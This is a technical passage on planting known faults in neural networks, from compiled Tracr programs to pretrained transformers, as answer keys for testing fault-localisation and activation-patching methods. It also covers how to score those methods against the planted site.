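**Recompiling an altered program** gives the most exact record of the site, because the compiler labels the component that computes each variable. For the processing fault above, the experimenter only has to change one line:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x") or (tokens == "a")
```

The same approach fails for the encoding fault. Suppose the programmer adds a line that turns every "a" into an "x" before the comparison. Lindner and colleagues designed Tracr to merge consecutive elementwise operations, so both lines end up in one MLP and the result is a processing fault, even though it looks like a misreading. To get an encoding fault, the experimenter has to edit the embedding table after compilation.

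Tracr also determines the layers and dimensions from scratch for each program. A one-line change like the one above should alter only the lookup table, but a larger change can rearrange the network, making a weight-by-weight comparison with the healthy twin impossible. Networks trained to follow a program have this problem even for small changes, because two training runs generally end with different weights throughout.

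**Overwriting weights** works on any network. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) has the largest published catalogue, with 52 fault-planting operations for seven small pretrained models, including BERT and GPT-2. The team built the DEFault-bench benchmark from the results. Four of the operations act on embeddings: zeroing the rows of some tokens, swapping pairs of rows, rescaling the embeddings that mark text segments, and zeroing a block of dimensions for all tokens. Other operations zero an attention head's query, key or value weights, scale an MLP's matrices, or replace a matrix with freshly initialised values.

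Re-initialising a matrix is the crudest way to plant a fault, because it wipes out everything the matrix contributed to every task. The record of the site is an exact list of the numbers that changed, but a single table can have two jobs. GPT-2 uses its embedding table again at the end of the network to turn the final vector into token scores, so overwriting the row for "a" damages both the reading of "a" and the scoring of "a" as an output. An experimenter could not tell this from the list, which would contain just one table.

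**A low-rank change** is a more delicate kind of overwriting. The experimenter adds to one matrix $W$ the product of two vectors:

$$W' = W + v u^\top$$

The fault changes the matrix's output for an input row vector $h$ from $hW$ to $hW + (h \cdot v)\,u^\top$. The vector $v$ determines which inputs trigger the fault, and $u$ determines what the fault adds to the output. If $h \cdot v$ is zero, the output stays the same. Both faults in the counting example have this form. The encoding fault is $E' = E + e_a(E_x - E_a)^\top$, where $E$ is the embedding table, $E_x$ and $E_a$ are its rows for "x" and "a" written as columns, and $e_a$ is a vector with a 1 in the position for "a" and zeros elsewhere.

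The experimenter knows which matrix contains the fault and which direction within that matrix, a more precise location than overwriting the whole matrix would give. In a compiled network, the experimenter can choose $v$ so that only "a" triggers the fault. In a trained network, superposition means that some unrelated inputs will probably also have a component along $v$ and trigger a weaker version of the same error.

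**Training only chosen neurons** suits faults that nobody can write as a formula, such as a false fact. The experimenter freezes all the other weights and trains the selected ones until the network gives the intended wrong answer. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes INJ, a benchmark from Chang and colleagues that provides ground truth for a related problem, locating memorised text in a language model. The limitation of training is that it establishes only that the fault lies somewhere among the chosen neurons. Nearly all of it may be in three of them, so the experimenter should not penalise an attribution method for returning only those three. Measuring how far each neuron's weights moved during training gives a rough idea of how the fault is distributed.

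**Corrupting values at run time** leaves the weights unchanged. A hook, which is code attached to one component, changes that component's output while the network is running. The experimenter can restrict the change to one layer, one position and one input, which confines the fault more narrowly than any edit to the weights can. The same corruption can also be repeated at different places in the network. *Not All Errors Are Equal*, for instance, varied the layer while keeping the submodule, the activation site and the flipped bit fixed.

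A hook simulates a fault in the network's computation, but it is a poor substitute for a fault in the chip. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, compared the two on three image classifiers. When they corrupted weights, at most about 10% of faults changed a prediction. When they simulated a bit stuck in a graphics card's registers or arithmetic units, the figure reached 31%, and up to 47.5% of the faults in one setting made the program crash or hang. Because many operations use the same register, a stuck bit there can't be traced to a single place in the network. Hardware faults are therefore unsuitable for an answer key made of layers and heads.

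The choice of which faults to plant depends partly on how realistic they are. *Taxonomy of Faults in Attention-Based Neural Networks* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) collected 555 real faults from 96 software projects and found that 52% were specific to attention. Within that group, 25% concerned the mask that controls which positions a head may use, and 21.9% concerned the query, key and value projections or the handling of multiple heads. DEFault-bench draws its attention faults from this taxonomy. Because these are mistakes that developers made in code, they are a good guide for debugging an implementation, but they give little information about what goes wrong in weights that a correct program learned from data.

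### Does the fault show, and only where it should?

The first step in confirming a fault is to check that the damaged network fails on the inputs that the experimenter meant to affect and works on the others. In the counting example, every input can be checked, because a vocabulary of a, b, c and x gives only 256 inputs of four tokens. The damaged network should get all 81 inputs that contain no "a" right. On the other 175, its output should be wrong from the first "a" onwards, by the fraction of tokens so far that are "a".

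Confirming a fault in a trained network requires a statistical test, especially if the network is trained further after the fault is planted. For each fault in DEFault-bench, Jahan and colleagues fine-tuned the healthy and the damaged model five times each, with matching random seeds, and compared the results in pairs. They kept a fault only if the damaged model did consistently worse. If a fault had no effect, the damaged model would do worse in all five pairs with a probability of $1/2^5$, or about 0.031, which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

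Many faults failed this test. Effects were detectable for 81.7% of the 1,955 faults planted in encoder models, which process a whole text at once, but for only 55.1% of the 2,141 planted in decoder models, which generate text one token at a time. An experimenter who damages a language model and skips this check may well be testing methods on an error that isn't there.

Jahan and colleagues had to discard the faults without a measurable effect, because a fault that produces no error gives a method nothing to trace. This also changed the mix of faults, which for decoders left 190 in MLPs and only 40 in the computation of attention scores. A method's average on such a collection mostly reflects faults that the network compensates for poorly.

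### Undoing the change

Next, the experimenter reverses only the planted change, which should bring back the healthy outputs. In the counting example, this means restoring one row of a table or one lookup entry. The repaired network should then match its healthy twin exactly, including its internal values.

Removing the fault should restore the original network, and checking that it does catches bookkeeping errors, such as a hook still attached from the previous run or a stored value that is out of date. Jahan and colleagues automated the process with code that saves the original weights and functions, plants the fault, and restores everything afterwards, so that no fault carries over into the next run.

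The check shows that the planted change causes the error, but the error may have other repairs, as the second fix for the processing fault showed. The same difficulty arises with faulty deep-learning programs. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) describes a benchmark of seeded and real faults in which further analysis of the real ones found additional valid repairs. A benchmark that scores methods by whether their suggested change fixes the output has to accept all valid repairs, while one that scores them on locating the origin has to accept a single site and reject working repairs elsewhere.

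### Comparing the rest of the network

The experimenter also has to show that nothing else changed. For weight edits, this means subtracting the healthy network's parameters from the damaged network's and checking that only the target differs. Jahan and colleagues did this for every weight edit, and also required the size of the change to match the intended size to within one part in a million. For faults planted with hooks, they confirmed that the hooks were attached only at the intended places and that the original function was restored afterwards.

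Comparing the two networks' internal values is a useful additional check. When both networks run on the same input, every value computed before the planted site should be identical. The two residual streams first differ after the first MLP with the processing fault, and from the embedding onwards with the encoding fault. The comparison therefore distinguishes between the two faults, but it requires the twin.

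In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a method around comparing a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. They copy the weights of one component from the second model into the first, keep the input the same, and measure how much of an internal signal for following the instruction appears. They argue that patching activations tends to find components that gather and pass on a signal, while patching weights comes closer to where training stored the ability. On a task that required answers in capital letters, activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers. Weight patching picked out neurons in earlier layers, and the two lists had little in common.

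This evidence concerns a learned ability, and there is no known circuit or planted fault to check it against. Sun and colleagues' models also differ in many places. If two networks differ at only one site, weight patching cannot identify the wrong site, because swapping any other component replaces weights with identical weights and has no effect. This makes weight patching an excellent way to confirm where a planted fault is, but if it is the method being tested, its success on such a pair is not evidence that it works.

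### Choosing the dose

A fault can also be too small to noticeably change the network's outputs. If it is too large, the outputs are wrong for every input, and a method can find the site just by looking for enormous values.

The usable range can be very narrow, as a third fault in the counting example shows. Take the healthy network and let the head at the second position include the third position, which it should ignore. Let $s$ be the new score for the third position, on the scale where Tracr gives included positions 1 and ignored ones 0 before multiplying by 100. On "x a x b" the second output is

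$$\frac{1 + e^{100(s-1)}}{2 + e^{100(s-1)}}$$

if the tiny weight on the start marker is left out. At $s = 0.9$ this is 0.50001, so the fault is practically invisible. At $s = 1$ it is 2/3, the result of averaging three positions equally. At $s = 1.1$ it is 0.99995, because the third position has taken nearly all the weight. Softmax hides the fault almost completely on one side of this range and lets it take over the head on the other.

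Jahan and colleagues suggest softmax as a likely reason that faults in attention scores so rarely had an effect in their decoders. Faults in the mask were among the most effective. A mask keeps a head from using later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, and the researchers replaced some of those entries with 0, which let the head use those positions like any others. They planted most of their adjustable faults at low, medium and high strength because they considered extreme faults easy to detect and not very informative.

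Trained networks also absorb damage in other ways. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensates. Normalisation explains some of this, because removing a component's contribution can shrink the residual stream, and rescaling then enlarges what is left. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that normalisation can make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and measured on the tokens where the head matters most. Models may partly absorb encoding faults too. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examines how language models recover from replaced or misspelt words. Tracr networks have no such normalisation, so a dose that works in the counting example may have no effect in a trained model.

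Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to measure the dose. They worked with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. If a neuron has the value $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. Setting a neuron to zero, a very common way to damage it, corresponds to a different $\lambda$ for each input. An experimenter who zeroes a neuron has therefore planted a mixture of weak and strong faults without knowing which input got which.

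In four language models, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the dose and measured how 81 later components responded. They call 52 of these components counterweights, which oppose the main neurons even in the undamaged model. When the main signal weakens, the counterweights oppose it less, so the verdict falls by less than expected. In Gemma-2-9B-it, one counterweight's contribution to the correct verdict went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the dose grew. The response was nearly linear between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$ and levelled off beyond that.

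Ahmad and colleagues conclude that most of what looks like repair was present all along. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation. This seems hard to reconcile with the 30% above, but their figure concerns mostly neurons in a true-or-false task, while the 30% concerns attention heads on ordinary text. Either way, components with healthy weights will change their output after a fault elsewhere, sometimes by a lot, and a method may wrongly identify one of them as the origin. Restricting $\lambda$ to between −1 and 1 at least keeps the damaged neuron within values that occur naturally.

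The same change can affect a model's output more at one site than at another. *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports that, in the last layer of a model answering yes-or-no questions, the MLP's input matrices tolerated injected errors better than the attention projections or the normalisation step did. If an experimenter plants the same bit flip at two sites and a method finds only one, that fault may have been easier to find because it had a larger effect on the output. It is better to match faults by their effect on the output. The two faults in the counting example have exactly the same effect.

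### Training after the fault is in place

These checks describe the network at one moment, and further training can invalidate them. Training adjusts every weight that could reduce the error, wherever the error came from. With the processing fault in place, it would probably lower the faulty lookup entry somewhat and also shift the embedding of "a" so that the MLP responds to it less. The outputs would improve, but the answer key would then list only one of the two places where the network differs from its healthy twin.

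Compensation can also develop far from the fault. Suppose an experimenter takes the network with the encoding fault, freezes its embedding table, and trains it on strings that have a single "a", always at the start. Before this training, the output at position $n$ is too high by $1/n$ on every such string. If the second MLP, previously idle, starts from small random weights, it can learn to subtract $1/n$, which corrects the output on every training string. On "x b x b", where the healthy outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, the retrained network would return 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. A method that attributes these errors to the second MLP is correct, but the experimenter's key still lists the embedding of "a" as the location of the fault.

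In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) observed something similar with learned abilities. They compiled Tracr networks that count one letter and fine-tuned them to count another. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the network could succeed by counting the old letter and adding a constant. In most settings, the attention head kept attending to the old letter. Its pattern changed only when the learning rate was fairly high and the training data did not allow the shortcut. In related networks that had learned to count from data, removing just 5 to 15 neurons sometimes restored the old ability. Jain and colleagues call such a thin layer of changes a wrapper.

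They did not plant faults, but a planted fault could survive fine-tuning in the same way, intact beneath a wrapper that hides it on the training data. This matters for DEFault-bench because its models are fine-tuned with the fault already present. Jahan and colleagues point out that a fault can alter the gradients, and through them the updates to other components. Their labels correctly record where each fault was inserted, but the damaged model and its healthy counterpart receive different updates throughout the run, so by the end the label no longer accounts for every difference between them.

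It is safest to plant the fault after all training is finished and leave the weights unchanged after that. If the experiment requires further training, the experimenter can undo the planted change at the end and retest the network. If the pre-fault outputs don't return, training has moved part of the error elsewhere or adapted other weights to the fault, so the planted site is no longer the complete correct answer for an attribution method.

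## Scoring a method's answer against the true site

A planted fault has one recorded site, but most methods rank all the components or connections in the network. A method can do well on one measure of correctness and badly on another, so the experimenter should choose the measures before running the method. The experimenter should also decide whether a site means a layer, a component or a connection.

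### Hits, rankings and distances

The exact-site hit rate is the share of planted faults for which the method's first answer is the planted site. The counting example has five possible sites: the embedding table, two attention blocks and two MLPs, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. But a method that always returns the first MLP would have a hit rate of 50% on an equal mix of the encoding fault and the processing fault, because the processing fault is in that MLP. Planting faults equally often at all five sites would lower that method's hit rate to 20%.

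Recall in the top $k$ is easier to satisfy, because the planted site only has to be among the first $k$ entries. It suits cases where someone will inspect $k$ components by hand. A random ranking of $n$ sites succeeds with probability $k/n$, so in the counting example recall in the top three is 60% by chance. Carriers inflate recall further. For example, the encoding fault passes from the embedding table through the first MLP and the second attention block, and a method that ranks these three in reverse order, with the origin last, still has perfect recall in the top three.

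Distance in layers gives partial credit for a near miss, but a method can get a fairly low average distance without examining the network. If faults are spread evenly over 24 layers, a random guess is 8 layers off on average, and a method that always returns layer 12 is only 6 layers off. Recording the direction of each miss is also useful, because answers that are consistently too late suggest that the method is finding carriers. Even a method with a small distance error can pick the wrong stage. If it confuses the embedding table with the first MLP, which is close by, it is wrong about whether the fault is in encoding or processing.

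### The area under the ROC curve

Automatic circuit searches usually score every connection, and researchers compare the scores with a list of the circuit's true connections. For any cut-off, the true-positive rate is the share of listed connections that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of unlisted connections that do. Plotting one rate against the other for every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one:

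$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{p\in P}\sum_{n\in N}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_p > s_n] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_p = s_n]\right)$$

Here $P$ is the set of true connections, $N$ is the set of all others, and $s$ is a connection's score. A random ranking gets 0.5 on average and a perfect one gets 1. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the ACDC search, used this measure on five circuits, and Gupta and colleagues used it on InterpBench. Both measured how well methods recovered healthy circuits, not faults.

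When true connections are rare, as they normally are, the AUC can be high even if many false connections rank above them. If 10 of 1,000 connections are true and a method ranks all ten directly behind 50 false ones, the AUC is $1 - 50/990$, or about 0.95, even though the first 50 entries in the list are all false.

A high AUC can also hide the wrong stage. In the counting example, every component can read from all earlier ones, which gives 15 connections between the embedding table, the four blocks and the output. Suppose a method returns the same ranking for both damaged networks, starting with these four connections:

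1. from the first MLP to the second attention block
2. from the second attention block to the output
3. from the embedding table to the second attention block, which uses only the positions
4. from the embedding table to the first MLP

With the encoding fault, the wrong value reaches the output through connections 4, 1 and 2. There are therefore 3 true connections and 12 false ones, which form 36 pairs. The method ranks 35 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.97. With the processing fault, only connections 1 and 2 carry a wrong value, and the AUC is 1. The average AUC is 0.99. Yet the top connection starts at the first MLP in both cases, so a reader would conclude that both networks have a processing fault. The method gets the stage right half the time, no better than random guessing.

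Gupta and colleagues compared two methods over many networks using a significance test and an effect size called $A_{12}$, the probability that a randomly chosen score from one method beats one from the other. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Their values for ACDC against the other searches ranged from 0.54 to 0.91. The effect size is useful because, with enough networks, even a difference too small to matter becomes statistically significant.

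### True stage against reported stage

A two-by-two table shows whether a method can tell encoding faults from processing faults. The invented counts below are for a method tested on 80 damaged networks, half with each kind of fault.

| True stage (invented counts) | Reported as encoding | Reported as processing | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding (40) | 22 | 18 | 55% | 40–69% |
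| Processing (40) | 6 | 34 | 85% | 71–93% |
| Both (80) | 28 | 52 | 70% | 59–79% |

The chance level follows from the column totals: the method reported "encoding" 28 times and "processing" 52 times. If those reports were unrelated to the true stage, the method would on average be right about 14 of the 40 encoding faults and 26 of the 40 processing faults, or 40 out of 80 (50%).

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest textbook interval when counts are small. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ faults, with $z = 1.96$, the limits are

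$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The method's overall accuracy is 70%, and the interval of 59% to 79% excludes 50%, so it does better than chance. But the overall accuracy doesn't show that the method mistakes 18 of the 40 encoding faults for processing faults, as expected from a method that often returns carriers.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of faults. With the same success rates, the method would get about 65 out of 80 right on a set of 10 encoding and 70 processing faults. That is 81%, which is higher only because the mix changed, and a method that always answered "processing" would get 87.5%. Averaging the success rates for the two stages avoids this problem, because the average stays at 70% whatever the mix.

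These intervals assume 80 independent tests. If the faults came from eight networks with ten faults in each, a quirk of one network could affect ten results, and the true uncertainty would be larger. Resampling whole networks, with all their faults, when calculating the interval would account for this. A worse design would run one damaged network on 80 inputs, which would test only one fault.

### False alarms on the healthy twin

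A ranking always has a first entry, even when the network has no fault, so the experimenter should also run every method on the healthy twin. In the counting example, the first MLP affects nearly every output, so a method that ranks components by their effect may well put it first in the healthy network. If the method still puts it first after the experimenter plants the processing fault, the answer counts as a hit even though the method has not responded to the fault.

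*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a similar check for circuit searches, using networks with reset weights that no longer contain the trained mechanism. When they replaced all values outside the circuit with zeros, two of the three searches could still find circuits that seemed to fit these networks. The researchers took this as a sign that these two searches are somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

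False alarms can be counted only if the method has a way to report that it found no fault, such as a minimum score. The experimenter can set the minimum on some healthy networks and measure the false-alarm rate on others. If 40 independent runs produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be around 7%. This check is meaningless for a method that copies values from the healthy twin, because copying between identical networks changes nothing and so can never cause an alarm.

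### When the answer key is in dispute

All these measures assume that the key is right. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that the keys for circuits people worked out by hand probably include unnecessary connections and leave out important ones. One of these keys, for completing a sentence with the right name, lists 1,041 connections in GPT-2.

There may also be no single correct circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia language models, using a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the input. They ran each search three times, with fresh examples of the same kind each time. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, but each circuit did about as well on the other searches' examples as on its own. If one of these circuits were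 used as the answer key, a method that found another would score lower even though its circuit works about as well.

The choice of unit can change a score greatly. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that all their searches on a model found and measured how accurately these alone performed the task, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.62. When they kept every outgoing connection from the same components, accuracy rose to between 0.51 and 0.99, with a gain of 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. In one InterpBench network, the broader unit that Geng and colleagues used turns 30 listed connections into 587. Both units are defensible, but scores that use different units are not comparable.

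A planted fault has a recorded site, but it may have several valid repairs, and counting these as correct can change a method's score considerably. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, tested four tools on 22 faults, 13 planted and 9 taken from questions that programmers had posted online. The study tests fault recovery, but its faults are in the program's settings, such as the learning rate, the loss function or the number of training rounds, not at known places in a trained network's weights.

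The key listed one set of faulty settings per program. If a tool reports the set $R$ and the key lists the set $T$, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap T|}{|R|}$$

Recall falls when the tool misses faults, and precision falls when it reports settings that aren't on the list. The tool DeepFD had the best average recall, at 0.31, and another tool, Neuralint, had the best average precision, at 0.23. The 0.31 overstates how well DeepFD locates faults, because DeepFD can report a wrong activation function without identifying the layer. Without the two faults where this matters, its recall is 0.21.

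The published outputs also show why a chance level is necessary. DeepFD can report only five kinds of fault, and on the planted faults it usually reported three or four kinds at once. Nine of the 13 planted faults were of a kind it could report, and it identified four of those. Choosing the same number of kinds at random would have identified 5.4 on average.

Humbatova and colleagues suspected that the key was rejecting good answers, so they searched for other repairs. They called the search neutrality analysis, after the idea that a change to a program is neutral if the program still works equally well. It goes through these steps:

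1. Start from the faulty program and make every possible change to a single setting.
2. Train each changed program ten times and take its average performance.
3. Keep the versions that do at least as well as the program they came from.
4. Add any version that does at least as well as the known repair to the list of accepted repairs.
5. Continue from the five best versions until nothing is left to try or 48 hours have passed.

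The search found an average of 69 alternative repairs for each planted fault and 28 for each real one, but none for four of the faults. The researchers then scored each tool against whichever accepted repair matched its answer best. DeepFD's average recall rose from 0.31 to 0.61, and Neuralint's from 0.22 to 0.39.

Part of this increase would occur for any tool, because a guess is more likely to match one of 70 accepted answers than a single one. The chance level therefore has to be recalculated whenever the key grows. The larger key also measures whether a repair works rather than whether the tool found the fault's origin. Accepting alternatives is fair for the real faults, because each came with a repair that somebody had suggested online, which need not be the only correct one. But for the planted faults, the researchers knew exactly which setting had been changed. DeepFD gained more on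 the planted faults (from 0.31 to 0.68) than on the real ones (from 0.30 to 0.50). Much of its improvement therefore came from credit for repairs that worked, in cases where the original key was already right about the origin.

The tools' low scores are also out of date. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), largely the same team gave the programs to GPT-4. Its average recall was 0.84 against the single key and 0.91 with the alternatives, and its precision was 0.39 and 0.46 respectively. It typically gave six or seven answers per program, so a programmer would still have had to rule out several.

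### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

The same distinction between location and repair applies inside language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where a model stores a fact predicts the best place to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, such as the location of a city or university.

To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It adds noise to the embeddings of the fact's subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restores the original values in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect at layer $\ell$ is the share of the lost probability that returns:

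$$\frac{p(o \mid \tilde s, v_\ell) - p(o \mid \tilde s)}{p(o \mid s) - p(o \mid \tilde s)}$$

Here $o$ is the right answer, $s$ is the subject, $\tilde s$ is the subject with noise, and $v_\ell$ stands for the restored values.

Hase and colleagues then used a method called ROME, which edits a single MLP matrix, to replace each fact with a false one, and repeated this at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect.

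ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer the researchers tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. It was among the most useful when the edit had to produce the right answer despite the same noise that tracing uses, where it added about 3 points.

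Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing measures where a model carries a fact, which is a separate question from where to intervene. They tested correct facts in an undamaged model, GPT-J, and nobody knows where it stores them, so the experiment can't show whether tracing located them correctly. Their conclusion is still a reason for a test with planted faults to score separately whether a method finds where the fault originated and whether it finds where to repair it.

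### Why faithfulness cannot replace an answer key

Researchers without an answer key often score a circuit by its faithfulness. They keep the circuit's components, replace the values everywhere else in the network, and measure how closely the output matches the full network's. If the network has a fault, a faithful circuit reproduces its wrong answers, but the score doesn't show which part of the circuit causes them.

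Faithfulness can also favour the worse of two circuits. Geng and colleagues showed this on ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in pretrained language models. All the models were healthy, so the evidence concerns circuits, not faults. For each task, they took the known or published circuit and replaced anywhere from a single part to 75% of it with parts from outside the circuit. They kept the size the same, so no circuit could score higher just because it was larger.

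They gave every circuit two scores. The faithfulness score $F$ measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 prompts. To compute it, they replaced the values outside the circuit with values from other prompts (resampling), averages or zeros. For all but one task, the behavioural score $Q$ is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 different prompts, always with resampling. They call a pair of circuits misranked if one has the higher $Q$ and the other has the higher $F$.

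Among pairs of edited circuits in the InterpBench networks, the misranking rate was between 0.7% and 16.3% with resampling and between 8.4% and 70.2% with zero replacement. Most of the mistakes with resampling were minor, and the circuit ranked higher by faithfulness typically had a $Q$ only about half a percentage point lower, compared with almost 14 points with zero replacement. In one of the worst cases, zero replacement misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between a network's known circuit and an edited one, and the higher-ranked circuit in the misranked pairs had a $Q$ 61 points lower on average.

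The problem also affects circuits found by automatic searches. When the researchers compared circuits from the same search, faithfulness misranked 8.7% of the InterpBench pairs with resampling and 28.9% with zeros. In the pretrained models, the figures were 18.0% and 41.2%.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, and replacing that input can change what they compute. The replacement values may disrupt one circuit less than another, even if the first is not a better account of the model. To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits whose $Q$ differed by at least half a point. They restored the full model's values on some connections outside the circuits and checked whether the circuit with the higher $Q$ then scored higher on faithfulness.

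Restoring a set of connections corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases. The researchers tried up to 50 sets for each pair, so one could have worked by chance, but they counted a success only if the same set also corrected the ranking on prompts not used in the search. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The test supports context distortion as a cause of these misrankings, but it doesn't provide a better score, because the restored values may contain information that the circuit would never have computed itself.

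The study's conclusions also depend on $Q$, which measures behaviour. A circuit with a high $Q$ reproduces the model's answers on new prompts, but Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it could do so without using the model's actual mechanism. They therefore claim only to have shown that faithfulness is a poor measure of behaviour, not that it identifies the wrong mechanism. Computing $Q$ also involves replacing everything outside the circuit, always by resampling, so some of the misranking under zero replacement may simply reflect a difference between the two kinds of replacement.

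The InterpBench results show that $Q$ can't serve as an answer key either. In nine of the ten networks, one gradient-based search returned circuits that were the same size as the known circuit but had a higher average $Q$. In one of these networks, the returned circuits matched the full model's answers 100% of the time, while the known circuit, which the network was trained to implement, matched them 97.78% of the time.

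## Testing activation patching

In the counting example, activation patching locates both planted faults correctly if the copied values come from the healthy twin. If the values come from another input to the damaged network, it places both faults in the embedding table, but only one of them is there.

### Setting up the experiment

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) distinguishes a clean run, in which the network gives the right answer, from a corrupted run, in which it does worse. The effect of a patch is the improvement over the corrupted run.

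For a planted fault, the corrupted run is the damaged network's run on an input it gets wrong. The donor run, which supplies the values, can be the healthy twin's run on the same input or the damaged network's run on a similar input that it gets right.

The experimenter also chooses the direction of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Copying values from a good run into a bad one (denoising, or restoring) shows which values are enough to bring the right answer back, while copying values from a bad run into a good one (noising, or breaking) shows which values the right answer depends on. They stress that the two are not symmetric and can identify different components.

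A site can be the whole residual stream after one layer, one component's output at every position, its output at a single position, or a single direction within that output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large sites and moving to smaller ones.

Common output measures are the probability of the right answer, its score minus the score of a wrong answer (the logit difference), and the KL divergence from the clean run's output. For longer outputs, *Alignment is Localized* (2025) compared the log probabilities of a preferred and a rejected response. Whatever the measure $y$, it helps to report the share of the error that a patch removes:

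$$\text{restored share} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{damaged}}}{y_{\text{healthy}} - y_{\text{damaged}}}$$

A share of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the healthy output.

### Copying from the healthy twin

On "x a x b", the healthy network returns 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, and both damaged networks return 1, 1, 1, 3/4. The table shows whether copying a component's output at all four positions restores the healthy answer.

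| Component patched | Encoding fault, healthy twin as donor | Processing fault, healthy twin as donor | Either fault, "x b x b" as donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | Yes | No | Yes |
| First attention block (idle) | No | No | No |
| First MLP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second attention block | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second MLP (idle) | No | No | No |

With the encoding fault, copying in the healthy embeddings puts a real "a" back into the residual stream, and the intact MLP leaves it unmarked. With the processing fault, the healthy embeddings are the same as the damaged network's, so copying them changes nothing. The first site that restores the output is therefore the embedding table for the encoding fault and the first MLP for the processing fault, and both are correct.

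This rule works for any single fault if the site is a whole component. Everything before the fault has the same value in both networks, so copying those values has no effect. Replacing the faulty component's output with the healthy one gives everything after it healthy inputs, so the network computes the healthy result.

Patching the second attention block, which is only a carrier, also restores the output. A method that reports the site with the largest effect cannot distinguish the origin from its carriers here, because patching any of them restores the full output.

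Patching smaller sites removes some of these ties. Copying only the MLP's output at the second position corrects all three wrong outputs, because the later positions read the mark from there. Copying only the attention block's output at that position corrects the second output but leaves the last two at 1 and 3/4. With the encoding fault, however, the embedding and the MLP still tie at the second position, and only their order shows which is the origin.

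As with weight patching between twins, success is guaranteed, so this experiment is better at confirming a planted fault than at testing a method.

### Copying from another input

An experimenter without a twin might use "x b x b" as the donor. Both damaged networks get this input right, and its correct output is the same as that of "x a x b". Copying its embeddings into the run on "x a x b" replaces the "a" with a "b". Neither fault affects "b", so both networks then output the correct 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The embedding table is the first site where patching restores the output in both, so the experimenter reports the processing fault as an encoding fault.

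The error comes from where the two runs first differ. The twin receives the same input but has different weights, so with the twin as donor the runs first differ at the fault. If the donor is instead a run of the same model on another input, the runs first differ at the embedding, wherever the fault is, because the tokens differ. On an equal mix of encoding and processing faults, the first-site rule would be right half the time, the same as a method that always answered "encoding".

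Heimersheim and Nanda note that a positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. If the model is completing "The Colosseum is in", a donor run on "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that deal with the landmark, while a donor run on the Italian version of the sentence identifies those that represent the language. Both findings can be correct without showing where an error arose.

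Patching between inputs still detects that something is wrong. In the healthy twin, the same patch from "x b x b" changes no output, because "a" and "b" have the same effect there. In the damaged networks, the patch changes the output, so these networks must treat "a" and "b" differently somewhere.

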